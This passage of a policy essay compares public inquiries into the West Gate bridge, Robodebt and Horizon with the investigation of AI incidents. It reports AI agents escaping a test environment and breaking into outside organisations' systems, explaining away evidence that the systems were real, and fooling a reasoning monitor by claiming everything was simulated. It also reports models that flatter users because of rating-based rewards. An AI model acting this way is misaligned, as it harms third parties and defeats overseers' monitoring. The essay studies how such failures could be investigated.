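Holmes called the Robodebt scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission's main achievement was to find out how the scheme had survived. In 2014, before it began, government lawyers had advised that its method of averaging income was not consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention the problem. Holmes found that officials had later misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. She also found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible for the original proposal and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected that finding.

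Holmes put recommendations for civil and criminal action against individuals in a sealed chapter, so that publicity would not prejudice any trial. This separated the public explanation from the punishment, which was slow. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it. Its inspector criticised how it had handled a conflict of interest, and in February 2025 the commission announced that it would investigate them. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

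The British case is a warning about blaming the person nearest to a failure. Fujitsu's Horizon system sometimes showed that money was missing from a Post Office branch when it was not. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible for the shortfalls, so it had no reason to look for a bug. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

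Under the Inquiries Act 2005, Williams could order people to give evidence and produce documents, and ignoring an order was an offence. This power mattered because the Post Office repeatedly handed over documents late. In 2023 Williams called one set of failures "grossly unsatisfactory" and said future requests would carry the threat of a criminal penalty. Some of the most useful documents contained legal advice, which organisations normally have the right to keep secret, but the Post Office and Fujitsu agreed to waive that right for relevant material.

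British law gave witnesses less reason than Australian law to be frank. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence had supported prosecutions, asked for a promise that the authorities would not use testimony to the inquiry in a criminal case. Williams declined to ask the Attorney General for one. Jenkins testified for four days in 2024 and could refuse to answer any question if the answer might incriminate him. Williams did better than the West Gate commissioners in one respect, because the state paid for lawyers to represent the sub-postmasters throughout.

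The first volume of Williams's report covered the harm to victims and their compensation, and left the detailed causes for a later volume. It found that the scandal may have led at least 13 people to kill themselves. Senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make mistakes, yet the organisation kept insisting that its data was always accurate. In May 2024, before either volume was published, Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions, after a television drama about the scandal caused a public outcry. The government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation by the middle of 2025. Police were investigating possible perjury, but had said they would study the inquiry's final report before seeking charges.

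These cases are good evidence that compulsory powers can uncover what people inside an organisation knew about a faulty system, but much weaker evidence that a public inquiry can diagnose the fault. In 2019 the Australian government conceded that a Robodebt debt was unlawful, and a High Court judge in London ruled, after a long technical trial, that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Both inquiries therefore started with the central technical question settled, whereas the West Gate commissioners had to determine for themselves why the bridge had collapsed.

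Robodebt and Horizon were also easier to examine than a language model. Anyone can check the Robodebt formula by hand. Horizon was large and badly documented, but it was ordinary software, and Fujitsu's engineers had recorded many of its faults in logs of known errors. An AI developer may have no record of a fault that its tests didn't detect. It will still have emails, meeting notes and test results, and an inquiry could use those as Holmes and Williams did.

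### Developers investigating themselves

Developers have run most of the investigations into attacks by their AI agents on real computer systems. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations, and it encouraged other developers to run similar reviews. A follow-up assessment in September added a fourth incident.

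All four happened in security exercises from the same outside supplier. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. It considered these faults more severe versions of ones it had already reported. It found no sign that the models had worked together, hidden their actions or pursued goals of their own.

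The company was frank about the incidents. It withdrew its July description of them as mainly operational failures, admitted that its pre-release tests had not warned of anything so serious, and published the full record of the worst one, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Such admissions are more believable than excuses because they damage the company. Outsiders could read the published record and decide for themselves whether the model had ignored the evidence.

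They could not check most of the rest, and the fourth incident shows why this matters. Anthropic missed it in July when it searched about 141,000 records of test runs. Staff came across the overlooked records in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, so preparing evidence for an outsider exposed a gap in the company's own search.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. But Anthropic also tested some of its monitoring software on the incidents, and the part that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's written claims that everything was a simulation. A reviewer based on Claude could have the same weakness. The scan did find the Mythos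 5 incident again, which is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew about it. An outside team with different tools would be a better check.

The September assessment also concentrated on the models, and Anthropic covered its infrastructure failures mostly in other posts. A company can investigate its model honestly without examining what its managers did. The West Gate commissioners would have wanted to know who was responsible for confirming that the exercises were cut off from the internet, whether anyone had raised doubts, and what the contract with the supplier required.

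Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. METR would have at least eight weeks, could see records from outside the period of the incidents, and could interview employees, who had permission to share confidential information. This is close to the access METR considers necessary. According to The Decoder, METR also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models and reproduce the behaviour.

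Other recent agreements show how much an evaluator's access and independence depend on the terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. That month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's, and stated that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

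METR could not publish more despite its wider access, which it used to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a different subject from the incidents. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and reveal that the redactions mattered, but readers cannot assess the missing evidence for themselves.

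OpenAI gave Redwood Research about 1,300 records of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, including the models' unedited reasoning. Redwood took no payment. Its agreement did not cover checking OpenAI's own report, which Redwood had not seen before publication. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) later asked OpenAI whether it had withheld any information from METR and Redwood. Investigators with the power to issue a summons could have answered that question themselves.

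A lack of legal power may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents, but funding cannot give it the legal right to enter a company's premises. Under the scheme that Ezell and colleagues recommend, investigators would ask companies for their records, and a company with something to hide could refuse.

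### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a standing board for failures of computer security. In February 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, with 15 members from government and industry. President Biden had ordered its creation after the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers got into federal agencies through a software update, and had told it to review that attack first. The department instead had it review a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and the Board never examined SolarWinds. Its second review was of Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers.

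The third review was the most impressive. It examined how hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023 and read the messages of senior American officials. The Board found that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft had made a series of avoidable errors, and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably obtained a crucial digital key, then found that it had no good evidence for this explanation. It did not correct the explanation for months, until the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

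The Board managed this without any power to compel evidence. The department had asked Congress for subpoena power but did not get it. Microsoft cooperated, perhaps because the federal government is one of its largest customers. Members kept their ordinary jobs, which led to conflicts of interest. The deputy chair, a security executive at Google, stood aside from the review of Microsoft, one of Google's main competitors.

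In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The Board was in the middle of its fourth review, on Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone companies. An executive order had created the Board, so the executive could empty it without asking Congress. An Act of Congress protects the NTSB better, though not completely. In May 2025 Trump removed one of its members, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term ended.

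### Proposals for a standing AI investigator

After the attack on Hugging Face, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in The Guardian for a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents (reported in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*). As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had done so with OpenAI's consent. Their proposed agency, modeled on the NTSB, would have technical staff, could compel documents and testimony, and could bring in groups such as METR.

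They also proposed limits to protect developers. Investigations would open only when an incident met a clear definition, legislation would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies did not face several inquiries at once. Each investigation would also be "bound to the incident", a limit that needs careful drafting. If the incident is defined as the few days in which the agents broke into other systems, investigators might have no right to examine the training done months earlier. The West Gate terms avoided this problem by covering indirect causes.

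Congress had not created such a body by the autumn of 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that no federal law defined an AI incident or assigned responsibility for investigating one, and that the White House's voluntary framework for AI companies had no process for public reporting. Reuters (2026) described one of several bills that would let federal authorities shut down AI models, and another that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits. Auditors check whether a company follows its procedures, usually before anything has gone wrong, and may never examine why a particular agent attacked a particular company. The FRONTIER Act would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include some events that harmed nobody.

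Congress can investigate for itself through committees, which can issue subpoenas and hold public hearings. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee inquiry into OpenAI's part in the attack and had sent the company 16 questions. But committees have few technical staff, their members want attention, and an election can change their priorities before they finish.

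StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a smaller proposal, which Michelle Sipics, a fellow of the Aspen Policy Academy, designed for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office exempts selected AI companies from some rules while it watches how their products work. If one of those products caused harm, officials, developers and outside experts would look for the root causes together, without trying to punish anyone. Companies in the programme would pledge to publish the findings.

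A pledge is weaker than a subpoena, but Utah has some leverage because it could refuse an exemption to any company that would not sign. A government buying AI services could use similar leverage by requiring access for investigators in the contract. Neither arrangement would cover a company that wants neither an exemption nor a contract.

Of these proposals, the federal agency comes closest to what an inquiry like the West Gate Commission could do. It would need its own Act of Congress, subpoena power and full-time experts, all of which the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked. A no-blame rule would suit most of its work. If a failure killed many people or involved the government itself, a public inquiry could take over the agency's evidence and examine who should be held responsible for the failure.

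### Foreign companies and secret evidence

A Victorian royal commission could not have punished anyone in London for ignoring its summons. Roberts and Brown of Freeman Fox gave evidence anyway. Their firm's reputation was at stake and the Authority might sue it, so they probably had more to lose by staying silent. An AI developer whose engineers, logs and model weights are all in another country might decide not to cooperate.

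British members of parliament met this problem in 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, repeatedly declined to appear before a committee investigating disinformation. The committee learned that an American businessman with copies of some internal Facebook documents was visiting London, and used Parliament's powers to make him hand them over. An inquiry can't count on someone with the documents happening to visit the country. Williams had an easier task with Fujitsu, because the company had a large British subsidiary with its own staff and records.

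Countries can ask one another for help obtaining evidence, but most of the treaties that cover this are for criminal cases or lawsuits, and a public inquiry is neither. Aviation has a better arrangement. The country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft are each entitled to send a representative. Ethiopia led the investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed there in 2019, and the NTSB took part for the United States, where Boeing built the aircraft. The agencies disagreed about how much attention the final report should give to the crew, and the NTSB published its objections. AI has no equivalent treaty. Until it does, the strongest option for a country is to make cooperation with investigators a condition of selling an AI service there.

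Military evidence is harder to obtain, even in an inquiry's own country. Governments have real secrets to protect, but they have also used secrecy to hide mistakes. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians killed in the crash sued. The Air Force refused to release its accident report on grounds of national security. In 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal in *United States v. Reynolds* without reading the report. In 2000 the daughter of one of the men found a declassified copy. It described an engine fire and neglected maintenance, and revealed almost nothing about the secret equipment.

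Someone independent therefore has to read the evidence, even if the public cannot. The inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing heard officers of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, in closed sessions. Its chairman, Sir John Saunders, then published a summary of their evidence and found that MI5 had missed a significant chance to take action that might have prevented the attack. Victims' families had to accept part of his reasoning on trust, but Saunders, unlike the judges in *Reynolds*, had questioned the officers and seen the files. An inquiry into a military AI system could follow the same procedure, with security-cleared technical experts.

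Military involvement does not always rule out a public investigation. The collision over Washington involved an Army helicopter, but the NTSB had jurisdiction because the other aircraft was an airliner. But if an AI system harmed people in a purely military operation, the armed forces would normally investigate themselves.

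## From findings to changed practice

However complete its evidence, an inquiry can prevent further failures only if other people act on its report. People did act after the West Gate collapse, though much of the change came through a second inquiry, Britain's Merrison Committee. The Royal Commission explained why one span had fallen, while the Merrison Committee wrote design rules that engineers applied to dozens of other bridges. The committee also used the Commission's findings to support its advice on how to organise such projects.

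### Five failures in four years

Brady's article for Engineers Ireland describes the five box girder failures between 1969 and 1973.

| Date | Bridge | What gave way | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 1969 | Fourth Danube Bridge, Vienna | Bottom flange, in three places | None |
| 2 June 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales | Diaphragm over a support | 4 |
| 15 October 1970 | West Gate, Melbourne | Top flange near mid-span | 35 |
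| 10 November 1971 | Rhine bridge, near Koblenz, West Germany | Bottom flange, halfway along an unfinished span | 13 |
| August 1973 | Zeulenroda, East Germany | Probably flange plates and stiffeners | 4 |

Firth (2020), in *Learning from history*, gives 12 deaths at Koblenz.

In Vienna, crews had built the middle span outwards from both sides and joined the two arms on a warm afternoon. When the steel cooled that evening, the top flange could not shorten freely and went into tension, which put the whole bottom flange into compression. Lowering the two inner supports would have prevented this, but the engineers had put that off until the next day.

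Crews at Milford Haven and Koblenz were using free cantilevering, which extends a span from a support with nothing under its far end. If the arm has length L and weighs w per metre, the bending moment is wL²/2 at the support and wL²/8 halfway along. In the finished Koblenz bridge, the moment at that halfway point would have been about zero, so the designers apparently put little stiffening there. During construction, that point had to resist a quarter of the moment at the support, and it buckled at a splice in the stiffeners, a kind of joint that had also been weak at West Gate.

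The Rhine bridge fell three months after the Victorian government published the Commission's report, so publication alone did not protect every bridge then under construction. The Zeulenroda collapse happened on the anniversary of the building of the Berlin Wall, and the East German authorities kept it secret. Outsiders could not learn from it until after the Wall fell in 1989.

### The warnings at West Gate

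The Authority asked Freeman Fox to recheck its West Gate calculations in early 1970, after people expressed doubts about the design. Charrett writes that the firm had made little progress by June, when its bridge at Milford Haven collapsed. An arm reaching 61 metres over the River Cleddau buckled at its support, where the diaphragm had too little stiffening.

Freeman Fox described that collapse as a once-in-a-lifetime event and pointed out that the Melbourne crews were not using free cantilevering. This difference gave little reassurance, because both bridges depended on thin, stiffened plates, and WSC's half-width method put unusual stresses of its own on those plates.

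The Authority then asked for an independent check of the West Gate design. The joint consulting engineers, whose own work was in question, commissioned the check from an associated firm in London. This compromised its independence, but the check still produced the September warning about overstressed splices. Construction continued during the check, and the checkers delivered their final report after the span had fallen.

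### The Merrison Committee

On 5 November 1970, three weeks after the West Gate collapse, Britain's environment secretary, Peter Walker, announced a technical committee on large box girder bridges. The committee had to consider whether the collapses at Milford Haven and West Gate called for changes to bridges about to be built in Britain, write interim rules for design and erection, and recommend research (Hansard, 1970). Its chairman was Alec Merrison, a physicist who ran the University of Bristol. Two consulting engineers, a professor of civil engineering and a director of a large steel company sat with him.

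The Merrison committee changed practice so quickly partly because, under its terms of reference, it had to produce instructions that a design office could use, whereas the West Gate commissioners had to find out what had gone wrong.

Walker received the interim report on 2 July 1971, twelve days before the commissioners submitted theirs in Melbourne. The interim report's design rules therefore cannot have depended on the Commission's published findings. The interim report also had an appendix on construction methods and contracts, so the committee had begun work on procedure before it could read the Commission's report.

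The Commission's influence is clearer in the committee's final report of 1973. Charrett says that the committee accepted the Commission's account of the collapse and relied on it considerably to support its own advice on contracts and procedures. The committee thought the failures of organisation and communication at West Gate were more relevant to other projects than the faults in the design. That was sensible, because on any large project two companies can each assume that the other has done a check, whereas few other contractors would lift a girder in halves.

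The committee's main recommendations were:

- a certified independent check of the permanent design, finished before work starts
- a certified check of the erection method by engineers other than the designers, with full details of the method and a right of veto over it
- a clear division of duties between the engineer and the contractor, with contracts that match it
- enough qualified supervisors on the site, with their tasks set out in writing

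Charrett's summary does not make clear whether the checkers or the design engineer held the veto. The difference would have mattered at West Gate, because Freeman Fox already had the authority to reject WSC's method and had approved it without checking the calculations, so giving the firm a veto might have changed nothing. Outside checkers with a veto would probably have found how little strength the half-girders had to spare. They might still have missed the concrete blocks and the unbolting, which people on the site improvised later. The committee relied on supervisors to prevent such changes by keeping the contractor to the agreed method.

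The committee needed to write new design rules as well as recommend checks, because a check cannot catch an error that comes from something no engineer yet knows. Suppose that such errors make up a fraction c of serious design errors, and that a competent check misses a tenth of the others. One check misses c + 0.1(1 − c) of all serious errors, and two independent checks miss c + 0.01(1 − c). If c is 0.2, one check misses 28%, two miss 20.8% and three miss 20.1%. Further checks would catch almost nothing more, and only research can reduce c.

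Many of the faults at West Gate in 1970 were mistakes in arithmetic, which a second firm could have caught. At Milford Haven the same year, the designers did not know how complicated the stresses in a diaphragm are, and neither did the people who wrote the codes of the time, so a second firm using those codes would probably have approved the design.

Merrison, quoted by Firth, said that no amount of writing codes and contracts could be guaranteed to prevent the results of "stupidity, carelessness or incompetence", although one could do a great deal to discourage them.

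### Checking the other bridges

Walker acted before the final report. Within a week of receiving the interim report, he was answering questions in Parliament about his decision to partly close 42 bridges to traffic and delay the construction of 61 others. According to Hansard (1971), he called the risk to bridges in service "very slight" but said he wanted to safeguard the public until engineers had reappraised the designs.

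In England, engineers applied the interim rules to highway bridges in service and to others that had not yet opened. Charrett reports that 32 of the 51 bridges in service (63%) and 28 of the 37 unopened bridges (76%) needed strengthening. Apart from two exceptional cases, the extra steel ranged from a negligible amount to 12.5%.

These figures measure how far the old designs fell short of the new rules, which might have been too cautious, so they do not show that 60 bridges were close to collapse. In March 1972, an MP named Duffy told the Commons that research at Imperial College suggested the surveys were largely a waste of time (Hansard, 1972). The minister, Graham Page, replied that the college had issued a statement supporting the rules. In May, Duffy asked what would be left of the economic case for box girders once the committee had finished (Hansard, 1972). The inspections are strong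 evidence that designers across England had made the same mistaken assumptions, but weaker evidence about how many lives the strengthening saved.

The work took a long time. By March 1972, 20 of the restricted bridges had passed and reopened, and six more had reopened after strengthening. Another nine were being strengthened or soon would be, and engineers had not finished appraising the other 16. At the end of the year, 19 bridges still had traffic restrictions, according to Hansard (1972).

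One obvious weakness of the inspections was that the office responsible for each design also reappraised it, with outside help only where it seemed appropriate. The common rules limited the damage this could do, because anyone with the drawings could repeat the calculation and check the answer.

### From emergency rules to routine approval

Temporary rules can lapse once people stop worrying about the accident that prompted them. British authorities kept these rules in force by moving them into permanent documents. The committee's design rules remained in use until a new national standard for steel bridges, BS 5400 Part 3, replaced them in the 1980s. The Highways Agency's *Design of Steel Bridges* (1991) lists them among the documents it superseded.

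The conference paper *Merrison Revolutionised Design after 1970 UK Box Girder Collapses* (2018) complains that the design rules were "over simplified" in BS 5400 and later in the European code. It urges engineers planning very large structures to go back to the original research. A short rule is easier to follow, but an engineer who does not know the reason for it may apply it to a structure it was never meant for.

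The independent check of erection methods became a government memorandum in 1974. The Highways Agency's *Technical Approval of Highway Structures* (2002) absorbed it into a general approval procedure. A 2025 edition from Standards for Highways still names the Yarra, Milford Haven, Koblenz and Danube failures as its origin. It works in stages:

1. The designer proposes a category from 0 to 3, according to how complex the structure is and how bad a failure would be, and the approval authority has to agree.
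2. For most structures above category 0, the designer writes down the methods and standards to be used. The independent checker and the authority approve this document before detailed design begins.
3. The designer and the checker certify the finished design. The authority reviews methods but leaves the calculations to them.
4. If the builders want to use a process that would affect the structure differently from what the designer assumed, they need agreement first.

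The last of these rules would have applied to the kentledge at West Gate, and a change to the approved methods would have reopened the approval. When a designer asks to depart from a standard, the authority also learns where the standard is out of date.

The procedure does not apply where there is no risk to the public, such as temporary works on an empty site. Workers there have to rely on workplace safety law instead. This gap is surprising given the procedure's origins, because everyone who died at West Gate was a worker.

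### The new West Gate and the new law

The New Zealand Press Association reported that in Melbourne the Authority turned to a consortium led by Redpath Dorman Long, a British firm that had bid unsuccessfully for the original steel contract. Work started again in 1972, and many of the survivors came back to finish the bridge. It opened on 15 November 1978. May puts the total cost at more than $200 million. Engineers have since strengthened the bridge again for heavier traffic. The Australian Steel Institute's *West Gate Bridge Strengthening* says traffic had reached 160,000 vehicles a day.

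Working conditions also improved. In 1970 the riggers on the bridge wore no harnesses, and welders used asbestos shields. Caprani reports that Victoria's 1985 safety legislation included measures already adopted on the site when rebuilding began.

The collapse itself, and the workers who remembered it, probably did more to bring about this law than the Royal Commission's report did. The NFSA says that the findings "paved the way" for stronger laws, but the commissioners had declined to examine whether the existing safety laws were good enough, and the Act came fourteen years after their report. Unions campaigned for safer sites throughout that period. The Act also followed the approach of the Robens Committee, which reviewed workplace safety in Britain in 1972.

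### Lessons learned twice

Engineers could have learned most of this from the Quebec Bridge in Canada, which collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed 75 workers. Its designers had underestimated the weight of the steel. Theodore Cooper, the eminent consultant who approved their work from New York, had objected when the Canadian government proposed that another engineer review it. Workers had noticed bent members weeks before the collapse. A royal commission of three engineers reported in 1908.

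Charrett thinks the profession must have forgotten the lessons of the Quebec inquiry, especially the need to engineer the erection properly and to have someone independent review the design, because Merrison's recommendations 60 years later were so similar. That claim needs some qualification, because generations of engineers regarded the Quebec report as a classic. They could have read about Cooper and still worked under contracts that gave nobody the job of checking an eminent firm.

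In 1977 the British engineers Sibly and Walker noticed that major bridge failures had come about 30 years apart: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and the box girders around 1970. They proposed that each generation of engineers extends a successful design until a once negligible effect becomes dangerous, and that by then the people who understood the design's limits have retired. Five events are too few to prove a cycle, but the mechanism is plausible.

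People can also learn the wrong lesson. The Tacoma Narrows collapse made engineers nervous of suspension bridges, which Brady gives as one reason box girders became popular. The failure of the King Street Bridge had encouraged the Authority to hire eminent consultants, and Charrett thinks their reputation then discouraged people from questioning them.

Caprani, who helps run a confidential reporting scheme for structural safety, says that Australia has not learned all the lessons of West Gate. He points to poor communication and inspection on modern projects, and to the Opal Tower, a Sydney apartment block whose residents had to leave after cracks appeared in 2018. Ten months earlier, a report for Australia's building ministers had warned that builders sometimes made safety decisions without independent oversight. Caprani accepts that large public projects get much better outside review than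 private ones.

A pedestrian bridge at Florida International University shows that even an independent check can fail. In March 2018 it collapsed onto a busy road that no one had closed, killing six people, while workers were tightening steel rods in a cracked part of the structure. A second firm had reviewed and certified the design, but it missed errors in the designers' calculations because it had not analysed the stages of construction. The resemblance to West Gate is uncomfortably close.

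### Would AI findings spread?

The English inspections were possible because many bridges shared a type of design, the physics of steel doesn't change, structural engineers belong to an organised profession, and the government could enforce its rules. Many AI systems also share a type of design, but AI largely lacks the other three conditions.

Thousands of AI products can run on one model, and those using the same version have exactly the same weights. A fault in the model is therefore more likely to affect all of them than a fault in one box girder bridge was to affect the others, since each bridge had its own spans, plates and stiffeners. Each product's instructions and tools may still hide the fault or make it worse. Different developers also use some of the same training methods. OpenAI found that rewards based on users' ratings can encourage flattery, so every other developer that uses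 such ratings can test its own models for the same effect.

Findings about AI go out of date much faster than findings about bridges. The formula for buckling held in 1971 just as it had in 1907, so a rule based on it could outlast any one bridge. If a developer replaces its model every four months, an inquiry as quick as the West Gate Commission, which took nine months, would report after two replacements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading developers, warns that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

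But a new model usually has some of the same problems as its predecessors. OpenAI's models passed on a tendency to mention goblins through the training data, and Anthropic's newer models still took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs of the exercise that had exposed such behavior in Claude Mythos 5. Findings about how a company works should stay relevant even longer, because a company that overrules its testers to release one model could do the same with the next.

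Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, go further and argue that AI is much less novel than many safety researchers assume. From disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, they conclude that people usually knew of the hazard beforehand but their organisations failed to act, for example because of constant rush or a culture in which nobody wanted bad news. West Gate fits this description well. But researchers who start from disasters, as they do, will nearly always find earlier warnings, because many projects that end safely have warnings too. To learn which warnings matter, they would also need to study projects that ended safely.

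The British appraisal rules also went to members of a profession. Walker could send the rules to every office in the country that was designing steel box girders, and chartered engineers there could understand and apply them. AI developers publish research and hire one another's staff, but no body licenses them or can strike them off for ignoring a known hazard. A profession can exist without licensing, though. Caprani notes that Victoria passed its law to register engineers only after the 2018 report on building safety, almost half a century after West Gate.

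Enforcement is probably the largest difference. The British government was responsible for the trunk roads, so it could close a bridge, delay a contract and pay for the strengthening without a new law. It advised other highway authorities to do the same and helped many of them with the cost. Governments own few of the AI products their citizens use. In this respect AI resembles private apartment blocks, where Caprani thinks review is weaker. As a partial substitute, governments could insist on independent audits when they buy AI systems, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

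### Checking every product built on a faulty model

If the bank's assistant emptied an account because of a fault in the underlying model, the same fault could be in a payroll system, a hospital's booking service and hundreds of other products. Checking them all would be the counterpart of the English bridge inspections. The sketch below is an inference from the bridge programme.

Someone would first have to list where the AI system is in use. Highway authorities knew where their bridges were. A developer that hosts its model knows which customers pay to use it, but may not know what they have built or who their own customers are. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot list the users and can only issue a public warning.

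The next step is to restrict the most dangerous products before testing them, as Walker restricted traffic. A deployer could require a person to confirm every payment, or limit the assistant to reading accounts. The restrictions have to come early because testing is slow. As with replays, n clean runs show only that the failure rate is probably below about 3/n. To be 95% sure a product will average less than one failure a year, testers need about three times as many clean runs as the product gets uses in a year. That is about 1.1 million runs for a product used 1,000 times a day, and about 1.1 billion for one used a million times a day. Testers need far fewer runs if someone knows what the dangerous situation is and the tests can begin close to it.

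Testers would also have to examine each product with its own instructions and tools, because a model's safe record in one product is poor evidence that it will be safe in another. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX was acceptable because it had worked in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences that pilots did not know about, and two of the aircraft crashed. Similarly, a model that has never sent a payment to the wrong person in one bank's system might do so in another's, where the account numbers have a different format.

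Software is much easier to repair than steel bridges. A developer can correct a hosted model once and change every product that uses the corrected version, while engineers had to add plates to each bridge separately. But the correction may cause problems in products that worked well before, so deployers would need to repeat their own tests. Some will have kept their products on the old version to avoid such problems, and they would have to choose to switch to the corrected one.

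The results should be public. Members of Parliament could ask how many bridges had passed, how many were waiting and which ones they were. After an AI failure, a developer could publish the same counts without revealing anything about its weights. Deciding in advance who pays for the tests would also help, since a small company that must pay for its own has a reason not to test thoroughly.

Such a programme would lack an equivalent of the Merrison rules. Using those rules, English designers could calculate whether a stiffener was strong enough, and others could verify the answer. Many faults in AI systems have no agreed pass mark, so two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

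### Independent checks of AI

By 2026 some leading developers were letting outsiders examine their systems, but Brundage and colleagues describe most outside assessments as relying on public information and public products. When developers allow deeper access, they negotiate individual contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Freeman Fox and its partner had similar influence in 1970, when they chose who would check the West Gate design.

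The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 to become the minimum for frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon, where auditors have more access to confidential material and examine the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

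They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and answer to an accrediting body. These measures directly address the weakness of the 1970 check. The approval procedure for British roads has a milder safeguard, which lets the designer propose a checker but requires the authority to agree. An AI regulator could adopt that rule without waiting for better auditing techniques.

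Kroll and colleagues doubt much of this. They class audits and documentation that focus on the model among the "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" that companies perform without knowing whether they make anyone safer. The criticism is weaker against Brundage and colleagues, who propose auditing the company as a whole and also warn against box-ticking. But neither work offers evidence comparable to the English inspections, which used a stated rule to sort 88 bridges into those that needed more steel and those that did not. If companies that passed an audit went on to have fewer serious incidents than similar companies that failed one, that would be good evidence for AI auditing.

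The calculation about shared ignorance also applies to AI audits, because an auditor who uses the same tests as the developer will miss what the developer missed. For bridges, c was the share of errors caused by gaps in knowledge about thin plates. It is probably larger for AI, since researchers understand much less about how training produces behaviour. Funding basic research and hiring auditors who use different methods would therefore help more than hiring a third or fourth firm to run the standard tests.

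In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. These stages resemble the approvals for a British road bridge. If a model later fails, investigators can compare its safety case with what happened.

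Safety cases owe much to a public inquiry. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that the operators of offshore installations submit safety cases to a regulator, and Britain made this a legal duty in 1992. The method has also failed badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had ruined its safety case, which was finished in 2005, and that the independent adviser had not challenged it properly. OpenAI's scheme is the company's own, so its value will depend heavily on whether somebody outside the company can read the argument and reject it.

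Britain has proposed that governments agree on principles of this kind. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. An international agreement could help protect people across borders, a problem that neither inquiry of the 1970s solved. British design rules did not protect the workers at Koblenz or Zeulenroda. But Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI. In 1971 Walker had a set of rules and the power to close a bridge that broke them. A minister who wanted to take a faulty model out of service would need similar rules and powers, and the Compact is so far only a proposal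 to agree on principles.
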